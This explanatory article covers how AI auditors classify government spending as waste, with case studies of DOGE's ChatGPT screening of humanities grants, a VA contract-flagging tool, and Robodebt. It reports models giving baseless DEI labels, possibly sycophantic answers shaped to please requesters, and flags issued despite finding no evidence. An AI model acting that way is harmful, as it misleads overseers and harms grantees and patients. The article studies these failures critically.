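# How an AI auditor should handle politically contested definitions of government waste

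## What do waste, fraud, abuse and improper payment mean, and where does politics enter?

Auditing public money means comparing what a government did with its funds against some standard of what it should have done. National audit offices and inspectors general (watchdogs inside US federal agencies) do this for the state, and journalists and campaign groups do it from outside. Some of them now use AI auditors for part of the reading. An AI auditor is an AI system that examines public spending or benefit claims and marks items as waste, fraud or error. It may be a large language model or a much simpler program. The requester is whoever sets the task, such as an inspector, a minister's aide, a campaign group or a private citizen.

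A mark of this kind is a flag, which means only that an item needs attention. A finding is a stronger claim, an auditor's supported conclusion that what happened fell short of a stated criterion. The criterion is the law, contract term, programme goal or other standard against which the auditor judged the item. Most of what follows depends on where that criterion comes from.

Fraud has a legal definition, so its meaning is fairly clear. Waste is harder to define. Someone who asks an AI auditor to find waste in an education budget may want to know whether new laptops are sitting unused in a warehouse, or may believe that the state shouldn't buy laptops for children at all. The auditor can check whether the laptops are being used, but whether the state should buy them is a political question, and an auditor that flags the purchases themselves as waste has taken a side.

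### Fraud, error and improper payment

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the federal government for Congress and writes the rules that other public auditors in the United States follow. Auditors call these rules, the *Government Auditing Standards*, the Yellow Book. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits (audits of how well a programme works) that began on or after 15 December 2025.

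The Yellow Book defines fraud as obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation, so a false claim is fraud only if the person who made it meant to mislead and gained something by it. GAO leaves that determination to the courts or a similar process and places it "beyond auditors' professional responsibility". Auditors discuss who had the incentive and opportunity to commit fraud, and they watch for signs such as missing documents or a history of improper payments. When the signs point to significant fraud, they investigate further to see whether it is likely. They can report at most a well-supported suspicion, and the same limit applies to an AI auditor, however accurate it is.

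Whether a payment is improper does not depend on anyone's state of mind. Congress defined an improper payment in the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance* as any payment that should not have been made, or that was made in the wrong amount, under a legally applicable requirement. The definition includes payments to ineligible people, payments for ineligible goods or services, duplicate payments, payments for goods or services never received (unless a law allows them) and payments that leave out an applicable discount. Underpayments count too, so an agency that sends a pensioner too little has made an improper payment.

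Error is one cause of improper payments. The official list of causes in the *Payment Accuracy FAQ* includes administrative or process errors, which are mistakes by a federal agency, a state or local agency or another party in entering, classifying or processing an application or payment. The list also includes failures to check death records or financial data, and files with too little documentation to show whether a payment was correct. Fraud can also be a cause. According to GAO (2026), all fraudulent payments are improper, but not all improper payments are due to fraud. Some fraud, such as GAO's example of passport fraud, involves no improper payment because it doesn't directly cost the government money.

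In public debate, people tend to treat these terms as interchangeable. Federal agencies reported an estimated $186 billion in improper payments across 64 programmes in fiscal year 2025, and the libertarian magazine Reason ran the figure under the headline *The Feds Wasted $186 Billion on 'Improper Payments' Last Year* (2026). The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), a think tank that follows the deficit, breaks the sum down in *Federal Improper Payments Total $186 Billion in FY 2025*. About $153 billion was overpayment. About $10 billion was underpayment, money that the government owed but did not pay, which is hard to call waste. About $8 billion was "technically improper", meaning that the right person received the right amount but an official skipped a required step. The remaining $14 billion or so was unknown. GAO notes that agencies treat a payment as improper when they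 lack the documents to tell whether it was proper.

Even the overpayments are not necessarily waste. Suppose a family whose income is slightly over the limit receives food aid. The payment is improper because it broke a rule, but it also fed a family that was nearly poor enough to qualify, so whether the money was wasted depends on what one thinks food aid is for. A proper payment can also be wasteful, as when an agency pays the correct price, on time, for software that nobody ever opens.

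### Waste and abuse

GAO defines waste as using or spending resources "carelessly, extravagantly, or to no purpose". Waste need not break any law, and GAO's Yellow Book relates it mainly to mismanagement, inappropriate actions and poor oversight. Its examples are travel or purchasing choices that go against policy or are "unnecessarily extravagant or expensive".

Each part of that definition compares the spending with something the definition leaves out. A hotel is extravagant in relation to the trip, and judging whether money was spent "unnecessarily" requires some idea of what was necessary. The gap is clearest in "to no purpose", because nobody can call an expense purposeless without some idea of which purposes count, and the reader has to supply that idea.

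Official wordings differ on this point. GAO's *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024), a two-page guide for officials, uses the phrase "without adequate purpose", which, taken literally, covers much more. Almost any grant has some purpose and so would pass the Yellow Book's test, but an auditor who asks whether the purpose is adequate has begun to judge the aims of public policy. GAO probably did not intend the change, since its web page for the same guide has "without purpose" in the summary and "without adequate purpose" a few lines further down. A language model that works from the text of a definition would still have reason to treat the two phrases differently.

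Other public bodies go further in the same direction. The Office of Justice Programs' *Preventing Fraud, Waste, Abuse, and Mismanagement*, a guide for organisations that receive Justice Department grants, describes waste as misuse through "excessive or nonessential expenditures", but leaves the reader to decide what spending must be essential to. The *Waste* section of the California Code of Regulations (2015) ties waste to taxpayers not getting "reasonable value" because a local decision maker did something inappropriate or failed to act. This requires a lapse by an identifiable official, so a programme that somebody merely dislikes would not qualify, but judging what is reasonable value still depends on what one values.

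GAO's Yellow Book does not require auditors to carry out specific procedures to detect waste or abuse, because deciding what counts as either is "subjective". Auditors who come across waste or abuse may consider whether and how to report it. The same standards do call for auditors to assess the risk of fraud. A requester who tells an AI auditor to find the waste in a budget is therefore asking for something the profession does not require of human auditors.

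Abuse is behaviour that falls short of what a prudent person would consider reasonable and necessary business practice. The term excludes fraud and breaches of law or contract. Examples include creating unneeded overtime and sending staff on the boss's personal errands. GAO's companion guide to abuse describes an employee whose agency lets them commute in a government car. Driving it on holiday would be abuse, but stopping for dinner on the way home is harder to judge and depends on the agency's rules and the circumstances. Identifying abuse therefore also requires judgement, but mostly about how a person in a job should behave, on which people of different politics tend to agree.

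They would mostly agree on GAO's examples of waste as well. The 2024 guide cites an agency that spent more than $35 million over several years on software fines and unused licences because it did not keep track of its purchases. Another agency paid nearly $440,000 in salaries to people who were not eligible for their posts. GAO calls that money wasteful because officials had not followed the hiring laws, and its reasoning does not consider whether the employees did useful work. In a third case, nobody had checked that a contractor met the safety requirements for buildings, and an inspector general identified up to $11.5 million in waste. These cases are good training for officials but a poor guide to politically contested requests, because in each of them the purpose or the rule was already settled.

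### The four parts of a finding

Auditors organize their judgements by breaking a finding into four elements: criterion, condition, cause and effect. In the Louisiana Legislative Auditor's manual *Writing Findings*, the condition is what happened, and the criterion is the standard it violates or the reason it is a problem. The cause is why it happened, and the effect is what followed or could follow.

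In a hypothetical contract, a county agrees to pay a company $3,000 for each air-quality monitor it installs in a classroom, up to 200 monitors. The company invoices for 200 and the county pays $600,000. An inspector then visits the schools and counts 170.

The criterion is the contract, which promises payment only for monitors in place. The condition is that the county paid for 200 monitors and received 170. The cause is that the payments office pays invoices without asking the schools to confirm delivery. The effect is that the county spent $90,000 on thirty monitors it never received, and thirty classrooms have no reading. If federal money funded the contract, this is also an improper payment, since the statute covers goods not received. It is fraud only if somebody at the company knew the true number and billed for 200 anyway, which a court would have to decide. The payments office was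 careless, so "waste" fits too, though the word adds little here.

In the Yellow Book, the cause is whatever explains the difference between the condition and the criterion, and the effect is the consequence of that difference. The criterion therefore has to come first, because without it there is no difference to explain or cost. An AI auditor that flags an item as waste without a criterion has only described the spending and labeled it.

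GAO accepts many kinds of criterion: laws and regulations, contracts and grant agreements, goals set by the audited body's own officials, technical standards, expert opinion, past performance, and benchmarks from other organisations. Suitable criteria are relevant, reliable, objective and understandable, and do not lead the auditor to omit significant information. Where a law, regulation or policy prescribes the criterion, auditors presume that it is suitable unless something indicates otherwise. Not every audit needs all four elements. If the task is only to establish the current state of a programme, the condition may be enough, and an AI auditor can often do useful work by reporting the condition without using the word "waste".

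### Disputes over facts, means and ends

Three people could call the monitor contract wasteful and mean three different things. The inspector means that thirty monitors are missing. This is a factual dispute that more evidence will settle, regardless of the county's politics.

A second critic agrees that all the monitors should be there but says the neighboring county paid $2,200 each, a difference of $160,000 on 200 monitors. Both sides want the classrooms monitored and disagree about the price, so this is a dispute over means. The neighboring county's price is a legitimate benchmark if the two counties bought the same thing, but they may not have. The more expensive monitor may also detect wildfire smoke, or the first county may require equipment made in the United States.

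The third critic sits on the county council and thinks schools should not monitor classroom air at all. This critic would consider the whole $600,000 waste even if every monitor worked and the price were the lowest in the country. The dispute is over ends, so two people can agree on every fact and price and still disagree about whether the monitoring was worth doing. An auditor could reach a finding of waste only by adopting the council member's view as the criterion, which a colleague who wants cleaner classrooms would reject. Evidence can still matter, since supporters might change their minds if it turned out that nobody ever looked at the readings.

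The same three disputes arise for programmes with very different supporters and opponents. The questions in the table illustrate what a requester might mean by calling each programme wasteful.

| Programme | Facts | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity grant to a university | Did the university run the courses it billed for? | Would a cheaper course have worked as well? | Should public money promote diversity? |
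| Fighter aircraft | Do the aircraft meet the specification? | Could drones do the same job for less? | Should the country prepare for that kind of war? |
| Crop subsidy | Did the recipient farm the land in the claim? | Would insurance steady farm incomes more cheaply? | Should taxpayers carry farmers' risks? |
| Energy subsidy | Did the plant produce the power it reported? | Would the company have built it anyway? | Should the state favour that source of energy? |
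| Private Medicare plan | Did members have the illnesses the insurer reported? | Could the government's own plan cover them for less? | Should private insurers run public health cover? |

A conservative requester is more likely to complain about a diversity grant, and a progressive one about an aircraft or a private Medicare plan (Medicare is federal health insurance for older and disabled people, and many get it through private insurers). Farm and energy subsidies have critics on both sides, who often want them gone for opposite reasons. Any of these requesters may have a sound complaint about facts. But an AI auditor can't tell from the word "waste" whether a requester is making a factual complaint or objecting to the program itself, and requesters don't always know either.

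The middle column is the easiest to misjudge, because a dispute over means often includes a dispute over ends. Suppose the Medicare plan costs the government more per member than the public version does, but also offers dental care. The extra cost is waste if the purpose is to cover hospital and doctors' bills at the lowest cost, but if the purpose includes wider benefits or a choice of insurer, some of the extra cost pays for them.

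GAO's *Conducting the Engagement*, its online guidance for auditors, uses a job-training programme to distinguish outputs, such as the number of people who finish the course, from outcomes, such as the share who find a job and are still working after a set period. Suppose two schemes cost $1 million each. Scheme A puts 100 people into lasting jobs, 60 of them in rural counties. Scheme B puts 130 people into lasting jobs, 20 of them in rural counties. A job costs $10,000 under A and about $7,700 under B, so an AI auditor that ranks by cost per job would flag A, even though A produces three times as many rural jobs.

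Suppose a rural job is worth *w* urban ones. Scheme A is then worth 40 + 60*w* urban jobs and scheme B is worth 110 + 20*w*, so A is worth more when *w* is greater than 1.75. No invoice or employment record contains the value of *w*. An auditor who ranks the schemes by cost per job sets it at 1, usually without noticing. That may be the right value, but choosing it is a judgment about how much rural employment matters.

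This suggests a test for whether a dispute is only about means. If the cheaper option does at least as well on every result that any party cares about, the extra cost is waste by everyone's standards. Cancelling unused software licences passes this test. If the cheaper option does worse on something that a party values, comparing the options requires deciding how much each result matters, which is part of choosing ends. Much of what people argue about in public budgets seems likely to fail the test, although the sums at stake in the cases that pass can still be large.

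Politics can also enter disputes over facts through the choice of what to audit. An AI auditor that checks delivery on every diversity grant and no defence contract will report failures only in diversity grants, though each report may be correct. A broader sample can correct this sampling bias, but it cannot settle whether the council member should care about classroom air.

### Three candidate answers

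One option is to stop using the word waste for disputes over ends. The Hoover Institution's *Government Waste, Fraud, And Abuse* (September 2026) takes roughly this approach, separating waste from "ordinary disputes over the size or priorities of government". The council member would then have a political objection and would need to call it that. The distinction is sensible, but requesters do not reliably observe it, and the phrase "to no purpose" lets them present a political objection as a claim of waste. An AI auditor receives the request as written, so it still needs a criterion for waste.

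The AI auditor could use the requester's criterion for waste. If a campaign group believes that schools should not monitor air, the auditor would list the whole $600,000 as waste by that group's criterion, much as a research assistant would. The requester set the task and may be entitled to an answer in their own terms.

The auditor could instead take its criterion from the law. According to GAO's guidance, legislatures usually establish a programme's purpose when they authorise it, and auditors may use that purpose as a criterion. The monitors would then be wasteful only to the extent that they failed to do what the council voted for. In some countries, state auditors must do something close to this because statute forbids them to question the merits of policy.

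An AI auditor could instead look for criteria that people accept whatever they think of the programme, such as whether the goods arrived, whether the county paid twice, and whether the same monitor was on sale for less. By these criteria, the thirty missing monitors are a clear finding and the higher price may be another. The auditor would refer the council member's objection back to the council.

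## What happened when US officials asked language models which spending to cut?

In the spring of 2025, officials at the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) asked language models which humanities grants had anything to do with diversity, and which contracts a health service for veterans could do without. Both requests resemble the council member's complaint about air monitors. The prompts later became public, so outsiders can see what the officials asked, what the model could read and what happened to its answers.

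### DOGE and its orders

President Trump created DOGE by executive order on 20 January 2025, according to federal judge Colleen McMahon's ruling on whether the humanities cuts were lawful, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (May 2026). He renamed a technology office and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. Despite its name, DOGE is not a government department. Elon Musk ran it at first. The order told agency heads to set up DOGE teams to advise them, but Congress never gave DOGE any power over grants.

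Trump issued another order the same day, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing*, which told agencies to end diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) grants as far as the law allowed. The title classes such programmes as waste regardless of what they cost or achieved. The council member objects to air monitoring on the same basis but, unlike the president, can't direct every government agency to act on that objection.

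A third order, issued on 26 February, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, and to end or change them where appropriate to cut spending or advance the administration's policies. An agency with tens of thousands of contracts couldn't read them all in a month, which made a language model attractive.

### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, funds work in history, literature, philosophy and related subjects. Outside experts normally review each application, staff and an advisory council make recommendations, and the chair decides. In early April 2025, DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that had already passed through this process. Scholarly associations and individual grant holders sued, and McMahon reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

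The review began inside NEH, where staff rated each grant awarded since January 2021 as high, medium or low for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", or marked it as not applicable. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, testified that the aim was to identify grants for possible termination. The ratings alone did not end any grant.

Two DOGE staff members, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Neither had experience of government or of judging research. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he conceded were subjective. The Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, an advocacy group's page on the case, points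 out that there were no similar searches for "white" or "heterosexual". Any keyword search is also crude, since "citizenship" matches a study of ancient Rome as readily as a campaign for immigrants' rights.

Fox then turned to the grants that NEH's staff had marked as not applicable. He gave ChatGPT each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer factually in under 120 characters, starting with yes or no, followed by a brief explanation. The spreadsheet column McMahon cites for this exercise has 1,162 rows. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it.

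ChatGPT received only the short descriptions, and Fox and Cavanaugh read nothing more. Cavanaugh testified that they didn't look at the applications or the projects' websites, and that he thought the descriptions were thorough.

Some of the answers are hard to defend under any definition of DEI. ChatGPT classified the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, as DEI. Its explanation was that the work would celebrate the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period. It also labelled the digitising of Boston Pops concert recordings from 1958 to 1979 as DEI because, according to its explanation, sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. A whaling museum's plan for a display around a whale skeleton got the same label, apparently just because the display was to be "inclusive". For a history of how the plastics industry got cities to rewrite their building codes, ChatGPT's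 explanation mentioned no social group. It restated the description and added the tag "#DEI".

Other answers depend on what DEI means, and Fox and McDonald applied the term differently even though they worked for the same administration and were carrying out the same orders. ChatGPT flagged *My Underground Mother*, a planned documentary about Jewish women in slave labour during the Holocaust, for amplifying marginalised voices, and Fox testified that it was "inherently related to DEI". DOGE also listed a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall University, but McDonald said that it did not relate to DEI and that he wouldn't consider it wasteful. He also disagreed with the flag on a project to digitise African-American newspapers from California.

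Fox merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff ratings into lists that gave each grant a yes or no and a "DEI Rationale". Nobody told McDonald that ChatGPT had written the rationales. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that a grant should continue if the rationale itself showed no DEI component, but that the decision was DOGE's. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox rejected the recommendation. Fox sent the termination letters with McDonald's name typed at the bottom.

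DOGE's cancellation lists held about 1,477 grants, and it spared about 40, among them projects to publish the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson. That is a cancellation rate of about 97%, not the share of grants that ChatGPT flagged. According to McMahon, DOGE ended 1,057 grants solely because it identified them as related to DEI. Even that number may not reflect ChatGPT's answers alone, since the lists combined them with the staff ratings.

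Once ChatGPT labeled a grant as related to DEI, that was apparently enough to end it, but grants without that label may have been canceled too. Cavanaugh agreed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep. Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a case in which he had overruled one. McDonald, however, testified that the aim was to "start afresh", and Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, said that DOGE came to want an end to any grant that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI. Their testimony suggests that ChatGPT mostly supplied reasons for cancellations that would have happened anyway.

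### What the court decided

ChatGPT's role came out only because McMahon ordered a fuller search. The government's first record of the decision contained fewer than thirty documents, none of which mentioned keyword searches or AI. After her order, the government produced about 3,700 more documents.

On 7 May 2026, Judge McMahon ruled against the government. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, because NEH grants support private people's expression and DOGE had withdrawn them over the viewpoint it saw in the work. They also violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, because DOGE had classified grants by race, sex, religion and similar characteristics without a rational link to any legitimate interest, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. McMahon wrote that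 DOGE "blatantly used" such characteristics, according to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026). She also held that DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. She ordered the government to rescind the terminations and forbade it to give the money to anyone else.

The government defended the cuts as a lawful way to carry out the President's orders and reduce spending. It argued that McDonald had made the final decision, that the dispute belonged in a court for contract claims, and that the state need not subsidise every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that Congress may choose what to fund. But Congress had not banned DEI in the humanities, and the NEH's founding law expressly encourages work on minority and tribal cultures.

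The government also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". This is probably the most practical part of the opinion for anyone who gives an AI auditor a task, because it means they remain answerable for how the auditor applies the criteria they supply.

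The ruling does not settle whether DOGE used ChatGPT competently. The quality of the method would have mattered most to the plaintiffs' claim that the terminations were arbitrary, but McMahon left that claim undecided because recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her court's power to hear it. Even a model that identified DEI grants perfectly would have led to the same free speech violation. On that claim, McMahon wrote that it made no difference whether the classifications were coherent, since DOGE had set out to remove grants for their ideas.

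The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the federal appeals court in New York is considering the case. The court could still overturn any of the holdings, but most of the facts about the prompt and the spreadsheets are not in dispute.

### The veterans' contracts

While Fox was working through the humanities grants, another DOGE recruit, Sahil Lavingia, wrote a tool to flag contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. Lavingia was a software engineer with no background in health care or government. He started on 17 March 2025 and finished a first version on his second day, using AI to write some of the code. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts and showed them to half a dozen experts in AI and procurement, who all said the script was flawed.

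The tool ran each contract through an OpenAI model twice. The first pass extracted details such as the contract number and total value. The second classified the contract as "munchable" or not, Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or about 2,500 words. Newer OpenAI models could process more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the department already had under contract.

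In the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, a total of more than $37 billion, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Often it had picked the wrong number from the page or read an outdated version of the contract. It didn't need to read the values from the contracts, because public databases already held them. Lavingia said that VA staff later corrected these mistakes.

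For the second pass, Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care. In a separate analysis, ProPublica found that the prompts left much of the rest to the model. They did not define "core medical/benefits", a "necessary consultant" or DEI, gave no way to tell whether a price was reasonable, and included nothing about which contracts federal law requires.

The model therefore flagged an internet contract because the service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". That is a fair reading of the instruction, but cutting the contract would leave a hospital without internet. The model also flagged a contract for keeping medical records and billing accurate, even though it described the work as essential. A third contract was for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model found no information about this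 contract and marked every field "not found", but still called it munchable, "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support".

Someone revised the prompt as the work went on. It includes a list of clarifications that Lavingia thought came from a session in which a colleague complained that the tool was not aggressive enough. ProPublica found that every clarification based on past errors dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag, rather than contracts it had flagged by mistake.

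The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". By the time ProPublica published its investigation in June 2025, VA officials had cancelled nearly 600 contracts, and ProPublica's reporters could match at least two dozen of them to the tool's list. One paid for maintaining a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments, and another for analyzing blood samples for a VA research project. The department would not explain how it had decided what to cancel, so the matches don't prove that the tool caused those cancellations.

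Lavingia admitted that the code made mistakes but said that people had checked the list before anyone cancelled a contract. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, called the review a "commonsense precedent" and said that contracting experts and senior staff examined each decision several times. He said the department would not cancel services to veterans, or work it couldn't do itself, without a contingency plan, and that it would typically end contracts that were wasteful, duplicative or for work its own staff could do.

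The numbers give this defence some support. Even if all 600 cancelled contracts had been on Lavingia's list, most of the flags had not led to a cancellation by then, so something was filtering them. It is less clear how well that filter worked. VA employees told ProPublica that in an earlier round, before Lavingia arrived, they sometimes had only a few hours to justify a contract. An internal email from that period limited the justification to 255 characters. That is too short to explain properly why a hospital depends on a maintenance contract, and reviewers with so little room to make their case may find it hard to overturn a machine's flag.

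Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King later asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations. They complained that the VA had not produced an accurate list of what it had cancelled, ProPublica reported. Without one, outsiders can't check how many of the tool's mistakes the reviewers caught.

### Which faults would a better model fix?

Both tools relied on models weaker than those available now, which partly explains their failures. But the models also had too little evidence, an undefined criterion and a question that invited a yes, and better technology helps with some of these problems much more than others.

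Missing evidence is the easiest problem to fix. A model that can read a whole contract is more likely to find that it concerns ceiling lifts, and one with access to a spending database can look up the price. A careful model would also report when it had found nothing, whereas the VA's tool made an assumption. In the humanities case, though, a better model would still not have seen the applications. Fox gave ChatGPT only a short description of each grant and asked for a reply of under 120 characters.

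A more capable model would also have made fewer absurd choices among the humanities grants, and would probably have seen that a whale skeleton has little to do with diversity policy. But it could not have settled whether *My Underground Mother* counts as DEI, because the answer depends on the definition. One dictionary that McMahon cites describes DEI as values and practices that give a group a culture of fair and inclusive treatment, which a documentary about the Holocaust plainly is not. McMahon herself adopted a broader idea, that DEI conveys the view that excluding historically disadvantaged groups is undesirable, and she thought that grants of this sort had some logical connection with it. For Fox, it was enough that the film was about marginalised women. All three readings are in use, and the requester hasn't chosen one, so a model cannot work out which is right by reasoning better.

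The VA's criterion has the same gap. "Directly supporting patient care" could cover only what happens at the bedside, or everything that bedside care depends on. The internet contract is munchable on the first reading and protected on the second. A well-informed model might guess that the department meant the second, and that guess would be safe because hardly anybody wants a hospital without internet. There is no such agreement about DEI. A better model can notice that a term has several meanings and ask which one applies, but Fox's prompt left no room for that because the reply had to begin with yes or no.

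The officials also worded their question so broadly that even a slight connection would justify a yes. Asked "Does this relate at all to DEI?" about a digitised concert recording, a literal-minded reader might say yes in good faith, because the recording makes culture available to more people and inclusion is partly about making things available to more people. The same reader would say no if asked whether promoting diversity is the project's main purpose. Neither answer shows that the grant is a waste of money, but a yes to the broader question was enough to end a grant.

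McMahon suggested another explanation. She would hardly have been surprised if ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that DOGE wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them to please the user. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to shift its answer toward what the requester seems to want. This explanation is plausible, but the answers alone can't confirm it, because a literal reading of "at all" would have produced many of the same ones. One test would be to run the same descriptions and question twice, once for a requester who wants to cut DEI grants and once for a requester who wants to protect them. Sycophancy would be the likelier cause if the answers changed, and the wording if they didn't.

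The corrections to the VA's tool pushed it toward flagging contracts. Suppose an official checks forty answers and finds four contracts the tool missed and four it wrongly flagged. If the official adds an instruction only for the missed contracts, the next version will catch more like them. It will probably also wrongly flag more contracts, because the prompt contains no new warning against doing so. After a few rounds, the tool flags far too many contracts, even though each correction was reasonable.

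A stronger model would not fix this and may do more harm, because it would follow the lopsided instructions more closely and write more convincing explanations, which a hurried reviewer would find harder to reject. Some of ChatGPT's rationales were so bad that McDonald could see they made no sense. It is mostly up to the requester to fix the problem by defining the term, allowing "can't tell" as an answer and correcting mistakes in both directions. The model can help by pointing out that nobody has done these things.

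### The housing department's tool

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has since planned a tool that would use better evidence. HUD sends about $77 billion a year to cities, housing agencies and other grantees. Its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that HUD does not know how they spend the money. According to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026), he wants an AI system to collect details of every payment from a grantee to a supplier, and the invoice or contract behind it. The stated aim is to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse.

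Dennis called a pilot with ten grantees a "great success", and HUD was working toward a launch on 30 September 2026. It is unclear whether HUD met that date. A week before, the tool was not in the department's public AI inventory, although a source at the agency said staff were updating the list. FedScoop contacted dozens of housing organisations and think tanks, and none knew about the tool. Housing and technology experts saw possible gains in efficiency, but they worried that small grantees couldn't afford to contest the system's errors and that officials might use it for political ends.

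An invoice is much stronger evidence than a one-paragraph description, and it can help settle factual disputes, such as whether a grantee paid the same bill twice. But if an official asks the tool which payments are wasteful without defining the word, the tool will have to decide what the term covers, as ChatGPT did with the Holocaust documentary, even though it has better evidence.

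## What went wrong in Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal?

Welfare offices mostly don't have to decide what counts as waste, because the law sets out who can receive a benefit and how much. Even so, automated checks in Australia and the Netherlands led officials to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people without good evidence that they owed it. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and used an unlawful method to calculate debts. The Dutch tax office used a scoring model to choose which parents on childcare benefit to investigate, and could take back everything a family had received because of a small mistake. An AI auditor could repeat most of these errors, even though neither government used a language model.

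### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls as their earnings rise. Employers tell the tax office only what they paid each worker over a longer period, often the whole financial year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the two records for years before Robodebt. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) contains an account of this older practice by Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 files with the biggest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer required the employer to supply more exact pay records before the department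 decided whether to raise a debt.

Robodebt kept the comparison but dropped most of the checking. A computer matched the records, and the department wrote to recipients telling them to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided that figure evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, a method called income averaging. In any fortnight when the averaged amount was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and the department tried to collect it.

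Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefit with no earnings. She correctly declares zero for those 13 fortnights. If her employer gave the whole year as the period of work, the system spreads the A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, assigning A$1,000 to each. She then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income during her 13 fortnights on benefit.

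The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Under simplified rules, in which a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, an income of A$1,000 a fortnight would cut her payment by A$450. She would have received A$6,500 over 13 fortnights and been entitled to all of it, but the department would claim back A$5,850, and the 10% penalty it added to debts would bring the bill to A$6,435.

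Averaging changes the result because a benefit cannot fall below zero. The A$2,000 she earned in each working fortnight could not reduce a benefit she was not receiving, but averaging moves half of that money into fortnights when she was receiving one. The method works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. For someone with small, irregular earnings, it can miss a real debt. Under the same simplified rules, a man who earns A$200 in one fortnight and nothing in the next, and does not declare the earnings, has received A$50 too much. His average is A$100, which is within the allowance, so the system finds no debt. Averaging was therefore a bad way to measure debts, even for an official who wanted to recover every dollar.

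Robodebt was also unlawful. The Social Security Act 1991 based entitlement on a person's actual earnings each fortnight. Holmes explained that this was because the benefit was meant to help people in the periods when they needed it. Someone who earned well in July and nothing in February was supposed to get help in February. In audit terms, the law set a clear criterion, actual fortnightly income, but the department never established the condition because it did not know what most of these people had earned each fortnight.

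### Who had to prove what

Before Robodebt, the department could demand money back only after finding that it had overpaid someone. Robodebt reversed the burden of proof by treating a discrepancy as enough to demand repayment unless the recipient could explain it.

Many people had no realistic way to disprove it. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or were unhelpful, and some people were reluctant to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online. Compliance officers had instructions to send callers back to the website.

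Other people never received the letter. The department sent it to the addresses in its records or to online accounts that former recipients had little reason to check. Some first heard of the debt from a collector.

Replying to a Robodebt letter did not always help. The website asked people to confirm the employer's name and their total earnings, and some did so because both were correct. Nobody warned them that the system would spread the total across the whole period, including months when they had not worked there.

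The department could have foreseen the result. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. Holmes concluded that, at full scale, 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection of passages from the full report by the campaign group Self Employed Australia. By 27 January 2017, according to the department's own figures, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the new online process, had debts that relied on averaging.

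These percentages count cases in which the department lacked the evidence to tell whether the person owed money, not cases in which the person owed nothing. The department would previously have checked with the employer in these cases, but under the new procedure it sent a bill instead. Some recipients had been overpaid, though not necessarily by the amount billed, and Holmes thought some of the real debts were probably smaller than the cost of collecting them.

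### The savings target

The government announced Robodebt in its 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from matching income records. The proposal was for 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 a review.

That forecast treated discrepancies as debts, but Holmes pointed out that a discrepancy does not necessarily mean an overpayment. She added that staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each of those years and had probably found most of the money there was to find. The remaining hundreds of thousands of files looked less promising.

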